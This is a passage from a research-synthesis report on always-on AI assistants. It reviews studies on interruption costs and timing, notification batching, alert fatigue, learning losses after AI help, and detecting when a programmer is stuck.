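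To show that the two policies are about equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the whole plausible range of differences falls within that limit. If they chose half a point on the nine-point test, they would need more than three times as many people as Kotalwar and colleagues had, even if both groups had the same average score.

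The case for offering help first is especially hard to test because it mainly concerns people who don't ask. In the calculus study, only 3 of the 77 people whose tutors waited never asked for help, so the study included few of the people whom early offers are meant to help. In Otmani and colleagues' study, about a third of people ignored the mentor that waited to be asked. Suppose that speaking first raises such people's scores by half a standard deviation, a large effect, and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect is then only 0.16 standard deviations. This study had 81 people, and a trial would need about 1,200 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

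A better trial could begin by giving everyone an assistant that waits to be asked and recording who rarely asks, even after repeated errors. The researchers would then randomly give half of those people an assistant that speaks first. If the benefit really is half a standard deviation, about 126 people would be enough to detect it.

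## What an interruption costs and how far good timing reduces it

So far, this report has used invented numbers for the cost of an unwanted remark to the programmer: 0.2 when she can spare the attention and 0.6 when she is concentrating hard. Researchers have measured parts of the real cost for decades, mostly by interrupting people with unrelated messages and recording their time, mistakes and mood. Their results give good reason to time interruptions carefully, mainly because good timing makes them less annoying. The evidence that it also saves people time is weaker.

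### Finding the place again

An interruption slows people down even after it ends. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University gave people a simple seven-step task on a computer, and Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports that an interruption of only five seconds slowed the next step. People had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do. The programmer has more to reconstruct, because she also has to remember which explanations she has ruled out and which one she was about to test.

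Some people never resume an interrupted task. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who broke off their pre-flight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a wind shear warning. They didn't resume the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed. The controller had good reason to call, so even a message worth sending can do this kind of harm.

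*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) studied ordinary office work by logging the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. The employees received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour.

| | Email | Instant message |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people responded to within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before they went back to any program they had left | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
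| Further time before they resumed the work, after an immediate response | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |
| Further time before they resumed the work, after a delayed response | 15 min 50 s | 12 min 2 s |

On these averages, someone who responded to an email alert immediately took about 26 minutes to get back to the original work. A hint would probably delay the programmer much less, because a note beside her code doesn't send her to another program. An email alert leads to an inbox full of other requests. People dealt with some of those and then wandered through other programs, so part of the 26 minutes was useful work. The study also had no comparison period without alerts, and the people Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed all said they habitually broke off to check email even without one.

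The last two rows of the table suggest that choosing a better moment may not save time. People who delayed their response to an email waited seven and a half minutes on average and finished paragraphs at a higher rate before switching, apparently to leave their work in good order. Yet they resumed that work no faster than people who had switched at once. They chose when to delay, so the two groups of interruptions may have differed in other ways. People did return sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible, which is a reason for an assistant never to cover the work it is commenting on.

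### Faster work and more stress

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager with a backlog of email. Each person answered three sets of 12 messages. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. The supervisor's questions were about human resources in one of these sets and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

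| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the email, excluding the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked about 10 per cent faster with interruptions and made no more errors, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. Mark and colleagues think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and felt more stress and effort as a result. A developer who logged only speed and errors would conclude that interrupting people helps them. Each set took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would get used to this or wear out.

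*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports the opposite pattern, with slower work and no effect on stress. Interruptions probably slow people down in some tasks and require more effort in others, depending on whether people can work faster to make up the time.

Interruptions on the same topic as the task were as disruptive as unrelated ones. This is a concern for an always-on assistant, whose remarks are usually about the user's task, although the supervisor only asked people for information, while a hint gives them some. Mark and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Mary Czerwinski, Edward Cutrell and Horvitz in which interruptions that fitted the task very closely made it easier. Apparently a remark has to help with the step the user is on, not just relate to her work.

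### What a better moment changes

Adamczyk and Bailey (*If Not Now, When?*, 2004) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one part ended and the next began. They used the points most viewers agreed on to predict the best and worst moments to interrupt. In theory, finishing one part of a task frees attention until the next part requires it (Bailey and Konstan, 2006).

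Sixteen students then edited documents, summarized short news videos and searched for academic publications. At a moment predicted to be the best or worst for an interruption, a news item filled the screen, and the student had to pick a headline for it. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after the student finished a correction, and the predicted worst was in the middle of one. Each student also did every kind of task once with an interruption at a random moment and once with none.

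Annoyance was 56 per cent higher and frustration 49 per cent higher when interruptions came at the worst moments rather than the best. Students rated the software 43 per cent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. But timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. The log recorded only whole seconds, so it could have missed small differences.

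The comparison with random moments is more relevant to a real assistant, because even one that ignored timing wouldn't always interrupt at the worst moment. Annoyance was 43 per cent higher at random moments than at the best ones. With only 16 students, that difference wasn't statistically significant in the paired comparisons, but the difference in time pressure was. Part of the gap between the best and worst moments came from the video task, in which a badly timed news item hid the clip the student was supposed to be watching.

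*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) found much the same with a robot. In the study, 42 people built wooden structures while a robot occasionally came in to ask for help. The robot timed its interruptions at random, on a signal from a person watching through its camera, or by using a model of whether the builder looked busy. When it used the model, people found it more considerate and it got more of its own work done, but the builders' output didn't improve.

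Some evidence suggests that good timing saves time. Iqbal and Horvitz cite earlier work by Iqbal and Brian Bailey in which people took longer to resume a task if the interruption came when their mental workload was high. So a badly timed remark may well slow the programmer down. Still, a designer can count on good timing to make an assistant less irritating, but shouldn't count on it to increase output.

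### Letting the user pick the moment

McFarlane compared four ways of deciding when to interrupt. His 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building, and each character had to bounce three times to be safe. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, 80 small matching puzzles also arrived. Each puzzle hid the game while the player solved it, but the characters kept falling.

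| Method | When a puzzle appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it arrived | Players solved puzzles promptly but made more matching errors and switched tasks most often |
| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a flash lasting 0.15 seconds | Players saved the most characters but put puzzles off and left more undone |
| Mediated | When the software counted few characters in the air | Middling results on most measures |
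| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Players switched tasks least often but saved the fewest characters |

Players chose when to be interrupted better than the software did, which supports letting the user decide. But the software measured how busy they were only crudely, and a current model that understood the game might do better. Negotiation also worked well partly because nothing terrible happened when a player ignored a puzzle. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) recommends negotiation except where even a small delay is critical, when it recommends interrupting immediately.

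No method suited everyone. Seventeen people liked negotiation best, but five ranked it last. People tended to play best under the method they preferred, so their rankings were a useful guide. Their answers to an earlier questionnaire, which asked among other things how well they handled interruptions, predicted almost nothing. An assistant might therefore let people try several settings for a day each and then choose, instead of asking on the first morning how they feel about interruptions. The physics students underrated the class that taught them more, but McFarlane's players were judging how the game had gone, which is much easier to see than how much one has learned.

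### Four ways to deliver a message

The simplest policy that follows from these experiments is to wait for a break between subtasks. The software must then recognize breaks without a person watching. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017) describes how Iqbal and Bailey approached this in 2007. Observers marked the breaks in recordings of people working. The researchers then looked for events in the computer's logs that coincided with those breaks, such as closing a program or switching to another document, and trained statistical models on them. Between 69 and 87 per cent of the predicted breaks were real, depending on the size of the break. For the programmer, likely breaks are the end of a test run and a switch from her code to the data file. Codellaborator's interventions also worked best just after the user had done something.

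If no break comes, a waiting message may arrive too late. Horvitz and colleagues proposed bounded deferral, which works as follows.

1. The user sets the longest acceptable delay for each kind of message.
2. When a message arrives and the user is busy, the software holds it.
3. If the user becomes free within the limit, the software delivers the message then.
4. If the limit passes first, the software delivers it anyway.

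Mehrotra and Musolesi report that, in data from 113 people, a busy person typically became free in about two minutes. Horvitz and colleagues suggested that medium-urgency email could wait three minutes and low-urgency email four.

With the invented numbers, a short wait could turn a harmful hint into a useful one, provided the delay doesn't use up the gain. Suppose the programmer is concentrating hard, so an unwanted remark does 0.6 units of harm. The assistant estimates a 0.4 probability that she wants help, and wanted help is worth 0.6. Speaking now is worth 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.12. If the harm falls to 0.2 at the end of her next test run, speaking then is worth 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

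An email still matters when the limit on waiting passes, but the programmer may have fixed her loop by then and no longer need a hint. The assistant should check again before giving the hint and drop it if she has fixed the loop. If she is about to overwrite the only copy of the invoices, the assistant should warn her immediately.

Messages that can wait for hours can arrive in batches. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to receive phone notifications as usual, in batches, or not at all, and surveyed them daily. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a later post about the experiment, reports that people who got three batches a day were more attentive and felt happier, more productive and less stressed. People who got no notifications had few of these benefits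 and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out. Because participants rated themselves and knew how their notifications were being delivered, their expectations may explain some of the effect.

Turning off email alerts at work also had mixed results. *Notifications and Awareness* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010) found that some people then interrupted their work more often to check for new messages, while others seemed to focus better. Someone who relies on an assistant to catch mistakes might similarly keep checking its panel when it shows nothing new. A regular time for minor remarks could reassure them that the assistant isn't withholding something important.

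Batched notifications did well on phones, although the scheduled puzzles did badly in McFarlane's game. The puzzles took over the screen every 25 seconds, regardless of what was falling, whereas a person can leave a batch of notifications until she has time for it. So a dot could sensibly save news of refunds and price drops for the evening. Batching is a poor fit for the missing December, because by evening the programmer will either have found it or missed her deadline.

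An assistant can also show a cue that the user is free to ignore. Adamczyk and Bailey recommend the smallest cue that will get the user's attention in the time available. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day and often wait minutes for them to finish. The participants wanted any help during the wait to stay in the background, and one expected to react to anything more insistent with "don't tell me what to do".

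The researchers therefore built Sidecar, a side panel that shows decisions the agent has made and ideas worth exploring. In a test with 16 people, users switched away from their task less and felt that their attention was less fragmented. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the main conversation. Suggestions that looked several steps ahead took the most effort. These users were waiting anyway and had attention to spare, so a silent note in the margin may demand more effort from a programmer who is in the middle of a thought.

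### When people stop reading

People who receive hundreds of useless messages may start to ignore the useful ones too, and an hour-long experiment is too short to show this. Hospitals call the problem alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, but many of the warnings don't matter for the particular patient. A doctor who sees enough of these learns to dismiss warnings, and may eventually dismiss one that matters. Dismissed warnings are hard to interpret, though, because dismissing one can be a sound decision, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years.

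Phone users behave similarly. Mehrotra and Musolesi report that people receive roughly 60 to 100 notifications a day and mostly swipe away the ones they find irrelevant, and that some uninstall apps that keep bothering them.

The programmer would also learn to ignore messages from the imaginary assistant that raised 29 false alarms for every ten welcome interventions. Suppose that after a few weeks she reads only half of them. There is then an even chance that she misses the warning about the invoices and overwrites them. The penalty of 0.2 for each false alarm covers a moment's lost concentration but leaves out the greater chance that she ignores later messages. A higher penalty would account for some of this. Reserving one distinctive signal for irreversible mistakes would also help, because she would have no reason to learn to ignore it.

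### Speaking aloud

The programmer can ignore a note in the margin until she finishes her thought, then skim it in a second. She has to listen to a spoken remark as it is said, and if she misses the beginning she has to ask for it again. Mark and colleagues found no difference between phone calls and instant messages, but they had told participants to answer both immediately, which removed the main advantage of text.

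But on-screen messages are sometimes more disruptive than speech. McFarlane's 2002 paper cites an experiment by Storch (1992) in which people entering data were disrupted more by on-screen messages than by phone calls or visitors. On-screen messages compete with work that needs the eyes, and speech with work that needs words. *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design* (Edwards, Janssen and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 43 studies in which voice systems impaired driving, but less than systems that drivers had to look at and touch. A cook with wet hands may well prefer a spoken reminder, while someone writing a difficult email probably won't.

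Edwards and colleagues studied how people interrupt by voice. They had 52 people ask someone playing Tetris short questions, such as whether the player had any pets. The game has few natural breaks because the pieces keep falling. People spoke up sooner when the researchers labelled the question urgent. Many said they had waited until the player seemed less busy. A few regularly began with something like "excuse me", but most rarely did.

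Participants thought the game was live, but the player was a recording, so the study can't show which approach disturbs a player least. Edwards and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better on continuous tasks if they were warned before an interruption or could postpone it. A voice assistant could offer both by playing a soft tone and speaking only if the user answers. This would work much like McFarlane's flash, and the user could ignore the tone and skip the remark entirely.

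### A polite moment can come too early

The experiments on timing measured lost time, errors and irritation, but rarely what people learned. According to the post about batched notifications, the researchers collected no objective measures of learning. The closest results concern memory for the interrupted task, and they conflict. Bluma Zeigarnik found in 1927 that people recalled interrupted tasks better than completed ones, but Mehrotra and Musolesi describe a later experiment in which people remembered a task better if they had not been interrupted. Neither experiment tested whether people could do a similar task later.

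An interruption timed to protect the user's concentration can still interfere with her learning. When a programmer's test fails for the third time, she has finished one subtask and hasn't begun the next, so software that looks for breaks would speak then, and she might not mind. But the failed test has just shown her that her last idea was wrong, and she is about to look for another. A hint then would replace the thinking that VanLehn and colleagues wanted tutors to leave to the student.

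Better timing makes an interruption less disruptive, but it doesn't reduce L, the learning she loses by getting help. Suppose the assistant finds a moment when interrupting doesn't disrupt her at all. With L at 0.5 and a 0.4 probability that she wants help, the full answer gains 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 from the chance that she wants it. It loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from the chance that she would rather have worked it out and can't unread it, so silence is still much better.

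A later break, after she has fixed the loop herself, would be a better time to explain the rule about `range`. But if she doesn't find the fault, every failed test brings another break, and the assistant can't tell from the breaks alone when she stopped making progress.

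## What people can do alone after AI has helped them

The value of L, the learning someone loses by getting help, has so far been invented. Several research teams have measured something close to it by letting people work with an AI system, taking it away, and testing what they can do alone. Their results range from a clear loss to a clear gain. Much of the difference seems to come from how much of the work the AI did and what the comparison group had instead.

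### Fractions after the chatbot disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems that grew from one step to three. A randomly chosen group had a chat sidebar running GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

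They then repeated the fractions experiment with a better design and ran a third experiment with reading questions like those in American college admission tests. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, which everyone worked on alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
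| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row is the least trustworthy, though it looks the most dramatic, because of a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would fail that check when working alone but pass it with GPT-5's help. This check and an attention check removed 26 per cent of the comparison group but only 3 per cent of the AI group.

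This could matter a lot. By a rough calculation, the AI group probably kept about 44 people who would have been dropped from the comparison group. If those people solved only a tenth of the final problems, the rest of the AI group solved 72 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group's 74.

In the repeat, Liu and colleagues had everyone try three easy problems alone at the start and used the results to decide whom to drop. The two groups then lost about the same share of people. The comparison group also had a sidebar, in case losing one was itself disruptive. It showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same time as the AI sidebar. The AI group still solved fewer problems, but the gap in the share solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

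The differences in both solving and skipping were larger in the reading experiment, but it had far fewer people. So there is good evidence that people solve somewhat fewer problems on their own just after using AI, but the evidence that they give up more often is more mixed. These effects are hard to separate because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. If people would have solved the problems they skipped, the extra skipping would account for about half of the solving gap in every row.

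Missing practice could be enough to produce the 6-point gap, because the comparison group had just practised on 11 problems while many people in the AI group had copied 11 answers. The results therefore don't show that 15 minutes with a chatbot damages anyone's grasp of fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might also give up because working alone feels slow after instant answers, or because people who never struggle don't find out what they can manage. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, because the test came immediately.

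### People who took answers and people who took hints

At the end of the repeated fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

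The people who took hints did about as well as the comparison group, and the people who took answers did worse. Liu and colleagues warn that this link may not be causal, because they randomized who got the AI but let people choose how to use it. Someone who wants to finish quickly and collect the payment will probably ask for answers and also skip hard problems later.

The people who ignored the AI show how strong this self-selection can be. They did the same work as the comparison group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher, a gap as large as the one between people who took hints and people who took answers. The AI can't have caused this gap because they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. All the groups had similar scores on the three opening problems, but those were too easy to test who would persist with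 a hard problem.

To find out whether hints are safer, a researcher has to decide at random who gets hints and who can get answers.

### Two tutors in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) came close to doing this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then took an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, while others also had one of two chat tutors built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

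The unrestricted tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The guarded tutor was instructed to ask what the student had tried, start by giving as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The scores below are out of 100 and are derived from the study's estimates.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
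|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Unrestricted tutor | 42 | 27 |
| Guarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

The unrestricted tutor raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or about 5 points. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and did not change exam scores.

The unrestricted tutor doesn't seem to have harmed students by teaching them GPT-4's mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its errors of reasoning didn't make students do measurably worse on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message was a request for the answer, which suggests that they copied it without thinking much about it.

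If so, a more accurate model wouldn't fix this. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 had the correct solution to every problem, and people still did worse afterwards. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* likewise found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the stronger ChatGPT-4.

The school trial is stronger evidence for hints than Liu and colleagues' comparison, because students didn't choose their tutor. But unlike the other tutor, the guarded one both held back solutions and had teachers' notes on likely mistakes. Either difference could have protected the students, and a general assistant watching a programmer's screen would have no such notes.

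The students misjudged the effects of both tutors. Those who had used the unrestricted one didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded one thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. Deslauriers's physics students similarly misjudged how much they learned from lectures.

### Programmers who met fewer errors

The programmer with the missing December is closer to the people in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

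The people who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They weren't significantly faster either, although all of them finished both programs and four people in the other group didn't. Some spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they lost the time it saved them.

The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. The typical person without AI had run into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Some of these errors came from misusing Trio, such as passing it the wrong kind of object, and fixing them required learning how the library works. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they resolved such errors. VanLehn's physics students also learned most about the principles they had trouble with.

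Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. The three groups that asked about concepts, or asked the assistant to explain its code, averaged 65 to 86 per cent on the quiz. The three that relied on it to write or repair their code averaged 24 to 39 per cent. The group with the lowest average, four people who kept asking the assistant to check their code and fix their errors, was also the slowest. These averages are only suggestive, because each group had just two to seven people and they all chose their own way of working.

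People who pasted the assistant's code did about as well on the quiz as people who typed it out by hand. If that holds generally, an assistant that tells a programmer "Change 12 to 13" teaches her no more than one that edits the line itself, so leaving her to do the typing may not count as restraint.

The quiz came minutes after the task, and nobody needed the Trio library for their job. Someone who uses a library every day may later learn what she missed the first time.

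### Notes that arrive by themselves

In these trials people mostly asked for help. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied help that appeared without being requested. Thirty students at the University of Michigan took notes while watching three lectures of about nine minutes each. An AI panel beside their notes showed something different for each lecture, and they could drag its text into their notes or ignore it. After each lecture they took a short test from memory, then revised their answers with their notes open.

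| What the panel showed | Score from memory | Score with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Organized notes, every minute or two | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Short summaries, about every 15 seconds | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| The lecturer's words | 11.9 | 13.3 |

Students did best with the middle level of help, the summaries. They edited 40 per cent of the summaries they took but only 8 per cent of the points they took from the organized notes, and some admitted that their minds wandered when the notes looked complete. The plain transcript left them more to do, but much of that was reading it while the lecturer kept talking. That isn't a desirable difficulty, because it takes attention away from the subject.

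Students did worst with the organized notes, even when they could look at them. They apparently found the notes harder to use because they hadn't built them themselves. Yet in interviews they valued the organized notes most for later review.

The summaries also arrived sooner than the organized notes, so some of their advantage may come from timing and not from how much work they left to the student. Since every student had some AI help, the study can't show whether any of it was better than no AI help.

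### Help that raised unaided scores

People sometimes learn more with AI help than they would have alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help, with 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. People with ChatGPT's help improved by 17 per cent, and people with no help by 1.85 per cent. ChatGPT's help produced larger gains than the tutors' help in every area, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

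This help included worked solutions, so it gave away far more than the guarded tutor in Turkey did. The result was probably better partly because people in this study who got no help had little to learn from when they were stuck, while the Turkish students without AI had a teacher's review, a textbook and their notes. Worked solutions are also what Sweller would recommend for beginners. The people who used them may have read them to learn, whereas the Turkish students had a reason to copy because their practice scores counted towards their grades.

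In the threshold, L seems to be positive when people can get answers to problems they are supposed to be practising, and near zero when a well-prepared tutor gives them only hints. It can be negative for someone who would otherwise have no explanation. The programmer is closer to the Turkish students with their textbooks if she has the Python manual open and knows how to use it. If she has nothing to consult, a clear explanation may teach her more than silence.

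### Making up one's mind before the advice arrives

People sometimes use an assistant for tasks they aren't trying to get better at. For example, after the programmer fixes the report, her manager may ask whether the company should keep her script or buy accounting software. The manager still wants her judgement, and the assistant's advice may replace it if she reads the advice before forming her own view.

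In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice. Their 199 participants had to choose substitute ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the simplest designs, people saw the advice and its explanation straight away. In others, they had to wait for the advice, click to see it, or make a choice first, which they could change after seeing the advice. People followed wrong advice less often when they faced these obstacles. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others.

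An always-on assistant could use the first of these obstacles by asking the programmer where she thinks the fault is before it gives a hint. If she says "the data file", she can then compare her guess with the actual fault, much as Kapur's students could compare their own measures of consistency with the standard one. This benefit is speculative, though, because Buçinca and colleagues measured the decisions people made with the advice in front of them, not what they could do later without it.

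An assistant that speaks first gives people no chance to commit to a view of their own beforehand. The effect may be hard to notice when its advice is only a few words at the end of a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others got suggestions for continuing their text from a language model set to favour one side. The suggestions pulled people's writing towards that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted the same way.

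The researchers deliberately slanted the model and surveyed people right after they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary assistant changes people's opinions or how long the change lasts. But it identifies a harm that the threshold leaves out. If the programmer types "I think we should" and the assistant offers "buy accounting software", reading three words barely interrupts her, and she loses no practice at anything she wants to learn. C and L are both close to zero, so under the rule the assistant would make the suggestion.

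OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature that predicts a user's next message, though Codex users are usually giving an instruction rather than forming an opinion. For a memo like the programmer's, an assistant could stay silent until she has written her recommendation and then point out what she has overlooked. She would still benefit from its knowledge, and the opinion she gives her manager would have started as her own.

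### When nobody asked

It isn't clear whether an always-on assistant would make the losses in these trials larger or smaller. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses when people don't have to write a question. Their participants reread the instructions and reworded their questions before sending them, and a few spent up to six minutes on a single question. Working out what to ask made them think about the problem, and an assistant that gives the answer unprompted removes that step too.

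Unasked help also reaches people who would have declined it. In the repeated fractions experiment, 37 people chose not to use an AI that would have given them every answer. An assistant that displayed each answer unasked would have taken that choice away.

On the other hand, when an assistant offers help unasked, its developer decides how much of the answer to reveal. When people could ask GPT-5 for anything, 61 per cent mainly asked for answers, whereas the calculus tutor that watched people's handwriting gave only occasional hints. An assistant that offers a few hints may therefore do less harm than a chatbot that answers everything on request.

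In the experiment closest to a complete takeover, *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Julia Leonard and colleagues gave young children a hard puzzle, and an adult either solved it for them or taught them how to approach it. The children whose puzzle the adult had solved gave up sooner on the next challenge. The researchers decided which children got which kind of help, so the result avoids a weakness in Liu and colleagues' comparison between answers and hints, where the least persistent people may have been the ones who asked for answers.

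When an adult takes over a puzzle, a child may conclude that it is too hard for her, or that adults will finish whatever she finds difficult. An adult programmer has years of evidence about what she can do, and may not draw any conclusion about her ability from an edit made by software. So the experiment is a reason to test whether unrequested edits make adults give up sooner, but it can't replace that test. It does suggest that an assistant should explain before it takes over, since the children who were taught also got help.

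Allyson Mackey, one of Leonard's co-authors, gives parents a stricter rule. "Do not step in until your child asks for help," she told LA School Report. When her daughter works on a puzzle or homework, Mackey reads a book or washes the dishes to look busy, because her daughter is then slower to ask for help and keeps trying longer.

An always-on assistant is visibly available all day. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the sidebar displayed an invitation to ask it anything at every problem. Some of the effect on persistence may come from having help so close, even if the assistant never offers it unprompted. A programmer who wants to practise could hide the assistant's panel for half an hour and allow only warnings about irreversible mistakes. She could still open the panel, but she would first have to decide for herself that she was stuck.

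## Whether an assistant can tell useful struggle from being stuck

An assistant that judges for the programmer whether she is stuck has to predict what would happen if it said nothing. She might find the faulty loop in two minutes, or she might still be changing numbers at random in half an hour. Her screen shows only what she has done so far, and the first few minutes can look the same in either case.

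### Signals of trouble

Time without progress is the easiest signal to measure, but a poor one by itself. Codellaborator treated 30 seconds of inactivity as a sign of trouble and mostly interrupted people who were thinking. *FLUID* (2026), a system that uses a camera to guide people through physical tasks, offers help with getting unstuck only if it continues to classify the user as stuck.

An assistant can learn more from repeated errors, especially if it compares them. Three runs of the same failing test with no change in between suggest that the programmer has run out of ideas, while three different failures suggest that she is testing one idea after another. Undone work is also ambiguous. Lumière counted it as a sign that someone needed help, but a careful programmer also undoes a change that didn't work before trying the next.

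Speech and typed replies can show more directly whether a user is stuck. Ahtisham and colleagues point out that an explicit request for help shows that a student knows she is stuck, while a hedged answer ("is it eleven?") suggests partial knowledge. But an always-on assistant usually has to decide whether to step in before the user has said anything to it.

Gaze and posture, like pauses, are ambiguous. A shopper who keeps looking from one product to another may want advice or may be happy to decide for herself. In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe such behaviour, forecast the result of each possible response, including silence, and choose one. It chose the preferred response in 64 per cent of 509 test cases, but in only 48 per cent without the forecast for silence. The forecasts may matter less for stronger models, since GPT-4o got 69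 per cent without this training. Most of the cases were synthetic, and the preferred responses came from rules and expert review, not from what shoppers did next.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as struggling. *Detecting Struggling Student Programmers using Proficiency Taxonomies* (2025) lists definitions based on time, attempts and success, and others based on debugging habits or confidence. It counts a student as struggling if she makes many attempts or never submits a correct solution. While she is still working, an assistant can't know whether she will ever submit a correct solution, so it has to predict this from her behaviour so far.

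### Programmers who break through

Kofune, Shimari and Matsumoto (2026), in *Predicting Struggling Students in CS1 Programming Using Keystroke-Level Editing Features*, tested how well software can predict whether a struggling student will eventually solve an exercise. They used records of 507 students doing Python exercises at a Brazilian university in 2019. In 11,999 cases, a student's submissions all scored zero until the last, which got full marks. In another 2,101 cases, every submission scored zero. They trained models to tell these groups apart using pauses, deletions, the amount of editing and the type of error.

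The best model was most accurate at the first submission. When comparing a student who stayed stuck with one who did not, it gave the stuck student the higher risk score 67 per cent of the time (a measure called the AUROC), compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Errors and other submission data alone gave 58 per cent, and editing time alone gave 47 per cent, no better than chance.

Sixty-seven per cent is too low for deciding when to interrupt. To catch 70 per cent of the students who stayed stuck, the model would also have to flag about 46 per cent of those who were going to solve the exercise by themselves, and only 21 per cent of its flags would be right.

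Prediction was harder for later submissions, and the figure had fallen to 55 per cent by the tenth. Kofune and colleagues suggest that students who have failed many times tend to make similar trial-and-error edits, whether or not they eventually succeed. Their models also treated each interval between submissions separately, so an assistant that used data from the whole session might do better.

An assistant couldn't simply sort students into those who need help and those who don't, because 86 per cent of the students broke through on some exercises and stayed stuck on others. Even a perfect prediction of who will solve an exercise would leave out what they learn from it, since a student who changes numbers until the test passes counts as having broken through.

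### Practice without mastery

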